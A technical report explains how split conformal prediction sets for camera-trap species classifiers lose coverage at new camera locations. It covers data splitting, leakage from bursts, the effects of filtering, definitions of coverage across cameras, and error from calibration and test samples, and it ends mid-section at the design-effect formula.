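# Testing prediction sets for image classifiers at new locations, with camera-trap species recognition as the main case

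## Camera traps, species classifiers and prediction sets

A camera trap is an unattended camera that takes pictures when an animal passes. Ecologists use camera traps to find out which species live in an area and how wildlife populations change, and many projects now run the images through a species classifier, a program that names the species in a photograph. Instead of a single name, the program can return a prediction set, which is a list of candidate names built to include the right one at a rate the user chose in advance, such as 90%. The standard method for building these lists, split conformal prediction, achieves the chosen rate as long as the images used to set its one adjustable number resemble the images it is later applied to. This condition usually fails for a camera at a new location. This report examines how far a survey can still rely on the lists there and how to repair them.

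### What the camera records and what the classifier returns

Most camera traps are attached to trees. As Birch and Morris describe in *Where wild things roam* (2026), a moving, heat-radiating body usually triggers a burst, a series of images over a few seconds, and the images in a burst mostly show the same animal. Each camera stays in a fixed place, called its camera location, so all its images share a background and come from the same local mix of species.

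Colombia's national camera-trap network, Red Otus, has 446 cameras and captured more than 100,000 images in 2025. The Snapshot Serengeti programme in Tanzania holds about 11 million. Birch and Morris note that identifying the animals in the largest collections by eye could take decades.

For each image, a species classifier assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list, and the probabilities add up to one. In a neural network, a final step called the softmax computes these probabilities from the network's raw outputs. SpeciesNet, an open-source classifier from Google, has 2,498 categories. Some are broader groups, such as the cat family, and others, such as "blank" and "vehicle", are not animals.

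People still check much of the output. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game, for instance, uses Google's SpeciesNet for a first pass and leaves the final verification to people. A single label doesn't show these reviewers how likely the alternatives were. The classifier would return "white-tailed deer" if that species had a probability of 0.97, but also if it had 0.46 and mule deer had 0.31. In the second case, a short list would show the reviewer both species, and the reviewer may have grounds for choosing between them that the classifier lacks. A list can also help when the top guess is implausible. According to its documentation, SpeciesNet may predict a kangaroo for an image from England if the user doesn't supply the country. A reviewer can quickly rule out the kangaroo and, if the right species is also on the list, has little left to do.

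SpeciesNet already indicates uncertainty in two ways. It outputs the five highest-scoring labels for every image, and when no species scores well enough, it can fall back to a genus, a family or simply "animal". Both help, but five labels are too many for a clear picture of an elephant and may be too few for a blurred image. A broader group can also lose information. For example, if an image could show either a young deer or a coyote, the smallest group that contains both also contains many other mammals. Neither method comes with a stated rate at which its answer includes the truth.

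If a classifier's probabilities were perfect, adding labels from the most probable downwards until their probabilities summed to 0.9 would achieve such a rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that this fails in practice because a trained network's probabilities are only a rough guide to its errors. The cut-off therefore has to come from outside the classifier, and conformal prediction uses a collection of labelled images to set it.

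### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik worked out conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. In its full form the method retrains the model for every candidate label of every new image, which is hopeless for a large neural network. Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. It needs only one trained model, at the price of keeping some labelled images out of training. The procedure has four steps:

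1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training the classifier. These are the calibration images.
2. Run the classifier on each of them and compute the score of the true label, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave it. A score near 0 means that nearly all the probability went to the right species. A score near 1 means that almost none did.
3. Choose α, the tolerated share of misses. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold.
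4. For a new image, compute one minus the probability for every label on the list. Every label whose score is no higher than the threshold goes into the prediction set.

Suppose a project has 99 calibration images and accepts one miss in ten, so that α = 0.1 and the target coverage, 1 − α, is 90%. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.88, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

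A new image shows a large animal at dusk, half hidden by a tree trunk. The classifier's list in this example has only five species, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-tailed deer | 0.46 | 0.54 | yes |
| Mule deer | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |
| Elk | 0.14 | 0.86 | yes |
| Moose | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |
| Coyote | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

The prediction set is white-tailed deer, mule deer and elk. If the classifier gives coyote a probability of 0.97 for a sharp daytime picture, the same threshold produces a set containing only coyote, because the probabilities of the other four labels add up to just 0.03. The threshold is the same for every image, so the size of the set depends on how widely the classifier spreads its probability.

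A better classifier would have lower scores on the calibration images and therefore a lower threshold. If the 90th score had been 0.40, a label would have needed a probability of at least 0.60, and the prediction set for the dusk image would have been empty. Empty sets are allowed and count as misses, which are part of the tolerated 10%. Other ways of defining the score give different results here.

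The formula can also give a position beyond the last score. With 99 images and α = 0.005, the position is ⌈100 × 0.995⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 scores. The threshold is then infinite and every set contains every label, which meets the target but makes the sets useless. A 90% target needs at least nine calibration images, though Angelopoulos and Bates have around 500 in mind.

### Why the threshold keeps its promise

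The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image, each paired with its true label, are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a fixed archive are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

If we knew the true label of the new image, we could compute its score too, which would give us 100 scores including the 99 from calibration. Under exchangeability, the new image has "no special status" among the others, in the words of *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025). Assuming no ties, its score therefore has a probability of 1/100 of holding each rank from 1 to 100.

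The true label is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. That happens when at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, which is the same as saying that it ranks 90th or lower among all 100. The probability of this is 90/100. In general it is

⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α,

and because rounding up moves the position by less than one, the probability exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only push it higher.

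The argument also explains the n + 1, which counts the new image along with the calibration images. With 100 calibration images, using the 90th smallest score would give a probability of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target. The formula uses the 91st, which gives 90.1%.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets then contain randomly chosen labels, with enough of them to include the true label at the required rate. The guarantee alone is therefore easy to meet, but a poor classifier needs larger sets to meet it.

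The argument does need a scoring rule that treats calibration images and new images alike. If some calibration images had also been used for training, the classifier would probably do better on them than on fresh ones, so their scores would be too low, and so would the threshold. The exact condition is that the calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable given the training data (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

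The 90% is an average over images. It refers to coverage, the share of images whose true label is in the set. Suppose that nine images in ten show deer and that the sets contain the right label for 95% of those. Coverage could then be as low as 45% for the other images and still be 90% overall. A reviewer looking at one image therefore can't take 90% as the chance that its set contains the right species, even if the set has only one label.

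The 90% guarantee also averages over draws of the calibration images, which a project normally draws only once. If its 99 images happen to be easy ones, the threshold comes out low, and coverage stays below 90% across the images the project processes with that threshold. Projects with harder draws end up above 90%. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the guarantee as marginal over the images and holding in expectation over the calibration data.

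### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibration images are used to set a threshold, but "calibration" also has an older, different meaning that applies to a classifier's probabilities. A classifier has good probability calibration if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the images to which it gives a 20% probability of elk should show an elk. Kasa and colleagues illustrate poor calibration with a self-driving car whose detection model reports an obstacle with 60% confidence when the true probability is 99%, or with 99% confidence when the true probability is 60%.

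Good probability calibration doesn't make a classifier informative. A classifier that ignored the picture and always returned each species' overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell one species from another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar example. Split conformal prediction also doesn't require calibrated probabilities. If a network gives a probability of 0.99 to nearly all its wrong answers, the true labels of those images have high scores. If there are enough of these images, the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow until coverage is right on average.

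The confusion arises partly because the usual ways of correcting a classifier's probabilities after training also need labelled images that the classifier has not seen, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call those images a calibration set too. Strictly, a project that wants to do both should correct the probabilities on one group of images and compute the threshold on another. Otherwise the scoring rule depends on the images that set the threshold but not on the new image, so it treats the new image differently. Below, "calibration images" always means the images used to set the threshold, and "probability calibration" means agreement between probabilities and frequencies.

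### What changes at a new camera location

Exchangeability fails when the new images come from a different distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the images used to build a system and that of the images it processes in use. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a work on real-time wildlife alerts, reports that camera-trap imagery has become a reference case for distribution shift in machine learning. Two special kinds of shift matter because they leave part of the distribution unchanged.

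In covariate shift, the images change, but the probability of each label given an image does not. Suppose sun-warmed grass keeps triggering a camera, so the field staff set it to record only at night. Nocturnal species now make up more of the collection, but any particular night image is as likely to show a fox as an identical one was before, because the staff selected by something visible in the picture. Coverage can still fall if the old threshold is kept. If 80% of the calibration images were daytime images, and the threshold covers 96% of those and 66% of the night images, coverage is 90% overall but only 66% once all the images are night images. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the mechanism with a similar case of two groups, in which the threshold comes out too low because the group with low scores is over-represented in the calibration data.

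Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while images with a given label look the same as before. For example, a disease might kill most of the deer around a camera between one summer and the next, without changing the vegetation, the light or how the remaining deer look. With the earlier figures of 95% coverage for deer and 45% for everything else, if deer fall from nine images in ten to five in ten, overall coverage drops from 90% to 70%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

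A new camera location usually brings both kinds of shift at once. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, lists what varies drastically between camera traps: illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequencies of the animals. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) treats each camera trap as a separate environment for nearly the same reasons. Even within the single region of Wakayama, the mix of species differs clearly between camera placements in *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of camera-trap images from Japanese farm and forest land.

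A change in fauna rules out pure covariate shift because it changes the probability of a label given the image. For example, a coyote and a wolf might be equally likely to produce a certain blurred grey shape that no other local animal would produce. Where coyotes pass the camera nine times as often as wolves, the probability that the blur shows a coyote is 90%. Where the two pass equally often, it is 50%. Label shift allows for this change, but it requires images of each species to look the same at both sites, and a coyote against snow and spruce makes a different picture from a coyote in dry grass. At a typical new location, both the scenery and the fauna change, so neither assumption holds exactly.

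Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can recover if each calibration image is weighted by how much more or less common its combination of image and label is at the new site. Estimating these weights is feasible mainly in the two pure cases, where they depend on the image alone or on the label alone. *WildIng* (2026), a work on classifiers that move between regions, notes that the species lists of two regions may not overlap at all. Weighting cannot make up for a species that is missing from the calibration images.

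Kasa and colleagues observe that no method can guarantee coverage without some restriction on the shift. This doesn't mean that coverage must fall. A site with open ground and large, familiar animals could well have lower scores than the calibration images, and the sets would then cover more than 90%. On real camera-trap data from new locations, though, the usual concern is undercoverage.

Even at a fixed site, seasons, habitat change and migration keep altering both the species and the backgrounds, according to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call exchangeability difficult to verify, and the blurred coyote illustrates one reason. Unlabelled images from a new site can reveal that the scenery is different, but finding out that the same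 blur now more often means a wolf requires labelling some of the images.

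## Splitting images so that the test resembles deployment

Before deploying a classifier, a project can estimate its coverage in the field only by holding back some labelled images and treating them as if they came from the deployment. The estimate is useful if these images differ from the training images in the same way as the future ones will. The choice of held-back images therefore depends on where the classifier will be used.

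### Three deployments and their splits

Many projects add cameras in a region where they already work. To match this case, the images are split by camera location, so that all images from each location go either to training or to the test. The backgrounds in the test images are then new to the classifier, while the species stay roughly the same.

A project that moves to a new region has to hold out a whole region for testing. According to Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, accuracy can collapse in a new region because the backgrounds change and species appear that were not in the training data. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) was the first dataset designed to study a new region with a different species list. *WildIng* runs a similar test with images from the Serengeti and the American Southwest. A prediction set cannot include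 a species that is missing from the label list, whatever the threshold.

If a camera stays in the same place, its images should be split by date, with training images from before a cut-off and test images from after it. Choosing test days at random is not enough, because they then come from the same seasons as the training days. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* repeats this split by date for successive time intervals at 546 cameras.

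These cases can combine. A project that will install new cameras next year should ideally test on images taken at locations absent from training and after the last training date.

### How a random split leaks

The easiest split, a random shuffle of all the images, matches none of these deployments. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) used 47,279 images from 36 camera locations in Alberta. Each trigger produced five images, one second apart. In one test, they trained on a random 90% of the images and tested on the rest. For a test image from a full burst, each of the other four images had a 90% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that all four were left out was about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The network had therefore been trained on a labeled near-copy of almost every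 test image.

Keeping bursts whole removes these near-copies, but training and test images from the same camera still share a background. If a camera faces the same fallen log for a year and nearly all its animals are elk, a network can learn to predict "elk" whenever the log is in the image. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes such models as tending to learn "the cameras as much as the animals".

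A leak is particularly hard to notice with prediction sets. If the calibration and test images come from the same random split, they are exchangeable, and coverage on the test will be close to 90% however much the network has memorised. Both groups contain near-copies of training images, so the scores and the threshold are low and the sets are small. At a new camera there are no near-copies, so the true labels have higher scores and the same threshold excludes more of them. A coverage check on a random split will therefore almost certainly succeed, and it provides very little evidence about coverage at new cameras.

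Bursts are simple to find when timestamps are reliable. *SatoyamaCT* groups images from one site taken at most 120 seconds apart, since cameras typically fire again within 5 to 60 seconds. Finding bursts is harder in old archives. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, could recover usable capture information from the filenames of only 38% of 48,364 British images, so he also compared every pair of images for visual similarity and kept linked images on the same side of the split. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2025), a dataset for recognising individual animals, uses visual clusters for the same purpose where timestamps are missing. A later check of Fergus's archive found no near-duplicates across the split, but 16–18% of the held-out images still shared a camera's framing with a training image, so his held-out test is partly a test of new encounters at familiar cameras.

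Even a test set from another source can contain images from the training data. Fergus also tested on MammalWeb, a British citizen-science archive. Of the 21,640 candidate images, 1,039 were exact copies of images in his own archive, and they came from 25 of the 51 contributors. He removed every sequence that contained a copy and also reported results for the 26 contributors without any. His check would have missed resized copies. Users of a ready-made model often can't check for copies at all, because they don't have its training images. *WILDS* left MegaDetector, a widely used program that finds animals in camera-trap images, out of its baseline experiments partly for this reason.

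### Measured losses at new locations

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, made the early comparison between familiar and new locations that is easiest to interpret. They chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, trained on ten, tested on nine others, and kept the last one for tuning. At the ten training locations, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have mixed a change of season into the comparison.

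The classifier's top guess was wrong for 19.06% of animal images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Splitting by day had kept each burst from being divided between the training and test images, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two groups. The unfamiliar scenery is the most likely cause of the higher error rate, though nine test locations is a small sample.

Schneider and colleagues found a larger drop. Their best network correctly classified 95.6% of the images in the random split and 68.7% of those from locations absent from training, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points over five choices of test locations for the latter. The gap of 27 points probably overstates the effect of moving a camera, because the leaked bursts raised the first figure and the second was lowered by species that occurred only at locations missing from training.

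Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained a model called MLWIC2 on images from 18 studies in ten US states. It reached 96.8% on a random tenth of the images. They then applied it to four other North American datasets:

| Dataset | Top guess correct | Correct label among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 91.3% | 93.8% |
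| Caltech Camera Traps | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24-detection | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri Camera Traps | 36.3% | 65.2% |

The top five labels form a prediction set of fixed size, so the last column shows that set's coverage. In Missouri, the set missed the correct label for more than a third of the images. One could not have predicted this, or how well the model would do in Saskatchewan, from the 96.8% on the random split.

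Newer networks still lose accuracy at new locations. Fergus's fine-tuned classifier had a macro F1 of 0.991 on held-out crops from his own archive. A species has a high F1 score if the classifier finds most of its images and rarely applies its name to anything else. Macro F1 averages this score over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. On the cleaned MammalWeb images, the whole system was right for 88.8%. The two measures differ, and the second also includes mistakes in finding the animals, so the gap between them only roughly indicates the loss.

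*SatoyamaCT* trained on two of three Japanese regions, tested on the third, and repeated this for each region, using the same measure throughout. With features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, accuracy on five common species was 97.5% in Mie, 95.5% in Shizuoka and 80.3% in Wakayama. With a weaker network, accuracy in Wakayama fell to 59.3%. When nearby camera placements within Wakayama were held out one at a time, the weaker network's accuracy ranged from 47.2% at the edge of a field to 76.0% at a site with only 75 images.

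Some classifiers avoid the usual drop in accuracy. *DeepFaune New England* reports 97% accuracy on out-of-sample images for a model trained on data from many locations, seasons and camera types. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a systematic review, finds that the classifiers that avoid the drop were trained on similarly broad data. Tabak and colleagues saw the same tendency when they added datasets one group at a time. Broad training data clearly helps, but accuracy differs so much between sites that a good result at one new site is weak evidence about the next.

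### The iWildCam splits

Researchers who study prediction sets for camera traps often use the *WILDS* version of iWildCam. It has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, and 182 labels, including "empty".

| Part | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| Validation, familiar cameras | from the same 243 | 7,314 |
| Test, familiar cameras | from the same 243 | 8,154 |
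| Validation, new cameras | 32 | 14,961 |
| Test, new cameras | 48 | 42,791 |

The benchmark calls the familiar-camera parts "in-distribution" and the new-camera parts "out-of-distribution". The new cameras were drawn at random first, and then the days at the remaining cameras were divided at random. All images from a burst stay in the same part.

The in-distribution test separates new encounters from images nearly identical to those in the training set. Comparing its results with those of the new-camera test gives an estimate of how much performance drops at an unfamiliar camera. For the benchmark's standard network, macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

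The comparison doesn't separate the effect of scenery from that of fauna, since a new camera changes both. It also doesn't show how the network would perform next year, because the test days lie among the training days. The two tests use different cameras, so some of the difference in accuracy may arise because the 48 new ones are harder or easier. *WILDS* argues that randomly drawing so many cameras should make the two sets about equally hard, but its own results show that this is only a rough approximation. Accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 validation cameras, which are also new to the network. That is nearly nine points lower than on the 48 test cameras, a larger gap than the one between familiar and new cameras in the two tests. Part of the reason is that the validation cameras have fewer empty images.

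The labels have errors too. Some ecologists give a whole burst the same label, so a frame taken after the animal left may still be labeled "impala". A prediction set containing only "empty" would then count as a miss, even though it is correct for that frame. These errors affect familiar and new cameras alike, but they mean that a measured coverage of 88% or 90% is only approximate.

Papers that use iWildCam do not all describe the same data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports about 201,399 training images from 323 locations and 60,029 test images from 91 others. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports 323,847 images in total and refers to the official splits. Anyone who reports coverage on iWildCam should therefore state the number of images and cameras in the copy they used.

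### Separate images for separate jobs

A project that builds prediction sets for a new site may need images for five jobs:

- **Training:** labelled images from which the network learns.
- **Tuning:** labelled images for choosing between networks or settings and for deciding when to stop training.
- **Computing the threshold:** the calibration images, also labelled.
- **Adaptation:** unlabelled images from the new site, from which some methods estimate how it differs from the old ones.
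- **Final test:** labelled images that measure coverage after every other choice is final.

Setting the threshold on the tuning images tends to make it too low, much as reusing training images would, because the project has picked the network that happens to do best on those tuning images. The iWildCam splits have no part reserved for calibration, so users have to take calibration images from the validation parts. Splitting the new-camera validation part by camera rather than by image keeps the calibration cameras out of the tuning.

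The choice of calibration cameras also determines which shift an experiment measures. Correia and Louizos use different cameras for training, validation and testing, and study the natural shift between the validation and test cameras, neither of which the network has trained on. This shift is probably milder than the shift from cameras the network trained on to new ones. The standard network did worse on the validation cameras than on the test cameras, so a threshold set on the validation cameras might be too cautious.

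Methods that correct for a shift need more data. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) learn weights from unlabelled images of both the old and the new distribution, and also need labelled calibration images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* adds unlabelled data for such purposes and leaves the labelled data unchanged. The unlabelled data may come from training, validation or test locations, or from extra ones.

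The source of the adaptation images determines what the final test can support. Suppose a method uses 2,000 unlabelled images from the 48 test cameras to adjust its threshold, and then covers 90% of the other images from those cameras. This is evidence that the method works at cameras from which it already has images, but much weaker evidence that it would work at a new camera. If the method adapts to the test images themselves, the result applies only to that batch.

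The weaker claim is often enough for a project. A team that collects its memory cards in autumn and processes the whole season at once has every image before it needs a single prediction set. It can reproduce that situation in its test by adapting and testing on the same cameras, keeping each burst whole. An alert system that must identify the first animal to pass a new camera has no earlier images from that camera to adapt to, so its builders should adapt on some new cameras, if at all, and test on others.

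People can adapt to a test set as well. Fergus chose his animal detector partly because it found about 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb images, compared with 84% for the alternative. He acknowledges that these images are therefore not entirely independent of the system he later tested on them.

### What filtering does to the coverage figure

Most researchers remove some images before testing. About 35% of the iWildCam images are empty, and keeping or removing them can affect the results more than the choice of method does. Suppose that 40% of a test set is empty, that the prediction sets contain "empty" for 99% of those images, and that overall coverage is exactly 90%. The empty images contribute 0.40 × 0.99 = 39.6 percentage points. The other 50.4 points come from the 60% of images with animals, so coverage for animals is 50.4 / 60 = 84%. The prediction sets therefore omit the correct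 species for about one in six animal images, although a reviewer might expect one in ten from the overall coverage.

The share of empty images also changes from site to site. Suppose coverage is 99% for empty images and 84% for animals at every site. A camera behind windblown grass with 70% empty images then has an overall coverage of 94.5%, while a camera with 10% empty images has 85.5%. The second would look like a failure at a new location even though the sets work equally well at both. Measuring coverage separately for animal images avoids this confusion. This matters more because recognising an empty frame seems to transfer better than recognising a species. A second model from Tabak and colleagues, which only separates empty images from animals, was 91–94% accurate on three datasets from other continents.

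Many systems first run a detector and classify only the crop around each animal, which removes the empty images and much of the background. In Beery and colleagues' experiments, cropping more than halved the error, to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. Removing only the empty images hardly changed the results.

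Testing on crops also leaves out the animals that the detector missed. If prediction sets cover 90% of the detected animals, they cover only 87% of all animals when the detector finds 97% of them, and 76% when it finds 84%. A strict cut-off on the detector's confidence makes the test easier too, because the animals that remain are likely to be the clearer ones. *WildIng*, for example, uses Serengeti crops only from images with a single animal and a detector confidence above 0.7.

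The number of images per iWildCam camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so an average over images gives the busiest camera as much weight as 44 median cameras. Dropping cameras with few images makes results for individual cameras steadier, and studies that treat each camera as its own environment, such as *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, have to choose a minimum number of images. But most surveys include cameras with few images, and a test that drops them doesn't measure coverage at those locations.

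Researchers also remove some labels or cap the number of images per label. *WILDS* removes test images whose label never occurs in training, so its test set contains no species that are new to the network. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* takes at most 1,000 images per class from each of its test datasets. This keeps common species from dominating the average result, but the average then reflects a different mix of species from the one the cameras recorded.

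Even when every rare label is kept, some species have too few encounters to measure coverage reliably. Schneider and colleagues had two test images of woodrats, and all three red squirrel images in Fergus's main test set come from one sequence. Measured coverage for such a species can easily be 0% or 100% by luck.

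## Defining coverage and estimating its margin of error

The statement that prediction sets reach 90% coverage at new cameras is ambiguous. Coverage and the number of images both vary from camera to camera, so the result depends on whether every image or every camera counts equally. The result is also an estimate from a limited sample, and its margin of error usually depends much more on the number of cameras than on the number of images.

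### Coverage of images and coverage of cameras

Take a test with K camera locations. Location k has m_k images, the prediction sets contain the true label for h_k of them, and coverage at that location is c_k = h_k / m_k. Pooled coverage gives every image the same weight:

pooled coverage = (h₁ + … + h_K) / (m₁ + … + m_K)

A team working through a fixed archive wants this number, because it shows how often reviewers will fail to find the right species on the list. An ecologist who compares sites would rather give every location the same weight, since a quiet site is as much a part of the comparison as a busy one:

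location-averaged coverage = (c₁ + … + c_K) / K

Both formulas describe cameras that are already in the test. A developer who publishes a classifier for others needs a statement about cameras that nobody has installed yet. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, explain the problem with schoolchildren: a researcher has data from several classrooms and wants to predict the test score of a child from a classroom outside the sample. For camera traps, the corresponding guarantee is

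P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is a random image from a randomly chosen new location, Y is its true label and C(X) is its prediction set. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* uses the name hierarchical coverage for this. Location-averaged coverage estimates the probability on the left if the test locations are a random sample of the places where people will use the classifier. Pooled coverage estimates it only if busy and quiet cameras have the same coverage on average.

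An average over all possible locations is little comfort to a reserve manager who has a single camera at a water hole. The manager would want to know how likely it is that the sets work at that camera. The same work defines (α, δ)-coverage for this purpose:

P(c_new ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction sets cover at least a 1 − α share of the images at a new location. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the sets would have to cover at least 90% of the images at four out of five new locations. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls this kind of guarantee batch coverage.

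The definitions can give very different results. For example, one camera might have 9,000 images with 96% coverage, while nine others each have 200 images with 75% coverage.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over images | (8,640 + 9 × 150) / 10,800 | 92.5% |
| Averaged over cameras | (96% + 9 × 75%) / 10 | 77.1% |
| Cameras with at least 90% coverage | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The pooled figure meets a 90% target even though the sets fall 15 points short at nine of the ten cameras. The 77.1% figure is the better forecast of coverage at an eleventh camera of the same kind. Judging by the last row, that camera will probably miss the target.

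Good hierarchical coverage does not imply good (α, δ)-coverage. If half of all locations had 100% coverage and the other half 80%, the average would be 90%, but only half of the locations would reach 90%. Only an average of at least 99% guarantees 90% coverage at nine locations in ten. If more than a tenth of the locations missed more than a tenth of their images, the average miss rate would exceed 1%.

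The two guarantees also rest on different assumptions. For hierarchical coverage, Lee and colleagues require the locations to be exchangeable and the images to be exchangeable within each location. Images in the order of capture violate the second condition because neighbours in a burst are nearly identical. Picking an image at random from everything the camera recorded restores it. Hierarchical coverage therefore applies to a random image from the new camera, and the first image after installation could be harder or easier to classify. (α, δ)-coverage requires only whole locations to be exchangeable, and the images within a location can depend on each other in any way. Split conformal prediction on pooled images guarantees neither kind of coverage. Methods that guarantee either kind need calibration images from many locations.

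Predicting the next image at a camera that has already supplied labelled images is a third situation, which Lee and colleagues treat as a fundamentally different problem despite the apparent similarity.

Published coverage figures need careful reading because they may exclude some cameras. For its species experiments, *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* kept only cameras with more than 100 images and dropped labels that occurred at few cameras, which left 219 cameras and 57 labels. It reports an "empirical 1 − δ", the share of test cameras that reached the target coverage, and an "empirical 1 − α", the average coverage among only those cameras. The second number can't fall below the target, however bad the other cameras are. In the example above, it would be 96%. This average can also fall when the sets improve, because a camera that just reaches the target enters the average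 and lowers it.

The share of cameras that reach the target also depends on chance. If the sets had a 90% probability of containing the true label at every camera, measured coverage would still fall slightly below 90% at roughly half of the cameras. A project that wants most cameras to reach 90% therefore has to aim for more than 90% at a typical camera.

### Error from the calibration images

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in measured coverage. The threshold depends partly on which finite sample of images was used for calibration, and the coverage measured at that threshold depends partly on which finite sample was used for testing.

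For independent images and continuous scores, the effect of the calibration sample has an exact description. Coverage given the calibration set, measured on unlimited test images from the same population, follows the distribution

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Beta distributions describe random numbers between 0 and 1. To see where this one comes from, replace each calibration score by the share of the population with a lower score. Whatever the classifier, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold, and the threshold is the calibration score at position n + 1 − l. Coverage therefore behaves like the number at that position among n sorted uniform random numbers, which has exactly this Beta distribution.

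With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points, so coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore consider about 1,000 calibration images sufficient for most purposes. With the 99 calibration images in the earlier deer example, the standard deviation would be 3.0 points. In general, the standard deviation is close to √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), from the variance that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, so halving it takes about four times as many calibration images.

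Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, turned this into a table of minimum calibration sizes. These are the values for a 90% target:

| Coverage within | With probability 90% | With probability 95% | With probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points of the target | 90 | 128 | 227 |
| 1 point | 2,429 | 3,448 | 5,958 |
| 0.5 points | 9,733 | 13,821 | 23,875 |

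The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026), but the lower tail determines how often a project draws a bad calibration set. Even with 1,000 images, almost half of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. Wang and Goel distinguish this average guarantee from a dataset-conditional one, under which coverage reaches the target for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. If the images are independent, a slightly higher threshold is enough to provide the dataset-conditional guarantee. Using the 913th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st would give at least 90% coverage for nine calibration sets in ten.

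These numbers are too optimistic for most camera-trap projects because their calibration images are not independent. A thousand images from 20 cameras contain much less information than a thousand from 1,000 cameras. The same problem affects the test images, where it is easier to quantify.

### Error from the test cameras

If the test images are also independent, the measured coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. The calibration set determines the true coverage, which is then the probability that each test image's prediction set contains the correct label. Marques and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) both derive this result. With 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for the test, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. This figure includes the variation from both sets and applies when testing whether the method works. A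 project that has already fixed its threshold and only wants to know that threshold's coverage can ignore the variation from calibration, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.95 points.

Prediction sets for images from the same camera tend to succeed or fail together. The within-camera correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if knowing that the set for one image missed the true label reveals nothing about other images from the same camera, and 1 if each camera has only hits or only misses. With m images from each camera, the variance of measured coverage grows by a factor called the design effect:

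design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

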